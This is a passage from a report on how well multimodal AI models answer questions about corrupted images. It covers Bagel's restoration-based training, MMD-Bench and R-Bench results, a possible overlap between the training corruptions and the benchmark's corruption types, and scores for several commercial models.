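2. The model practised on another 24,000 examples, with rewards mainly for correct answers. The requirement to resemble the clean picture no longer applied.

The researchers also built MMD-Bench, which applies 16 corruption types at three levels to six existing sets of questions, with about 8,400 questions in all. Clean scores for the same questions are available, so readers can see how much accuracy each level costs. At the hardest level, the averages over the six sets were:

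| Model | Clean (%) | Hardest level (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 66.9 | 59.6 | 7.3 |
| After the first stage | 69.3 | 63.0 | 6.3 |
| After both stages | 70.3 | 65.0 | 5.3 |

Accuracy at the hardest level rose by 5.4 points. Accuracy on clean images also rose, by 3.4 points, so most of the improvement is not specific to corruption. The accuracy lost to corruption shrank by the remaining 2.0 points, or about a quarter.

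To check whether the restored version helped, Hao and colleagues replaced it with the same kind of list made directly from the damaged image. Accuracy fell from 65.0% to 62.1%. This suggests that restoration supplies useful information, though accuracy may also have fallen because the model was never trained with this substitute. The trained model selected restoration for 36% of the images at the hardest level and 5% at the mildest.

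Bagel's training examples also had 16 corruption types in the same four groups as MMD-Bench, at three strengths, and these appear to be the benchmark's own types. If so, the results measure accuracy on corruptions seen in training, which the 2019 training rule for ImageNet-C was meant to exclude. R-Bench, an earlier collection of degraded pictures by other researchers, is a better test. Bagel's accuracy there rose from 61.6% to 67.1%. Cleaning the pictures with a separate, ready-made restoration program, without changing Bagel, raised accuracy to 65.1%, over half of that gain.

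The R-Bench scores do not show how much of the rise was a general improvement, because the comparison includes no scores on clean images. Hao and colleagues write that R-Bench does not provide clean versions of its images. But Sui and colleagues use a measure from R-Bench that divides accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones, which implies that clean versions exist.

Asking Bagel to reason in words did not help at the hardest level, where it averaged 60.0% over the six sets and R-Bench with reasoning and 60.2% without. This agrees with the results for Qwen's thinking models, where reasoning could not make up for information missing from the picture.

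### Commercial models

Hao and colleagues also tested three commercial models at the hardest level of MMD-Bench. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the six sets, and the average over all six and R-Bench:

| Model | MMBench | MMVP | RealWorldQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.0 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 76.1 | 71.0 | 72.4 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.3 | 72.3 | 69.2 | 71.2 |

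MMVP tests visual details that CLIP tends to miss, and RealWorldQA uses everyday and driving scenes. The researchers report that the commercial models also lost accuracy under corruption. The scores above combine general ability with robustness, so they cannot show how much accuracy the models lost.

Sui and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 of their questions fell from 68.0% on clean images to an average of 60.4% across all 19 corruption types and five severity levels. They chose these questions because small models changed their answers on them, so GPT-4o would probably lose less accuracy on ordinary questions. With only 100 questions, its clean score alone has a margin of error of about nine points.

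These models are no longer their makers' strongest, and the GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro versions tested on LAION-C are older still. The exposure tests by Jung and colleagues included newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but covered only one kind of change on physics questions, so they provide little evidence of how these models would handle blur, compression or heavy noise.
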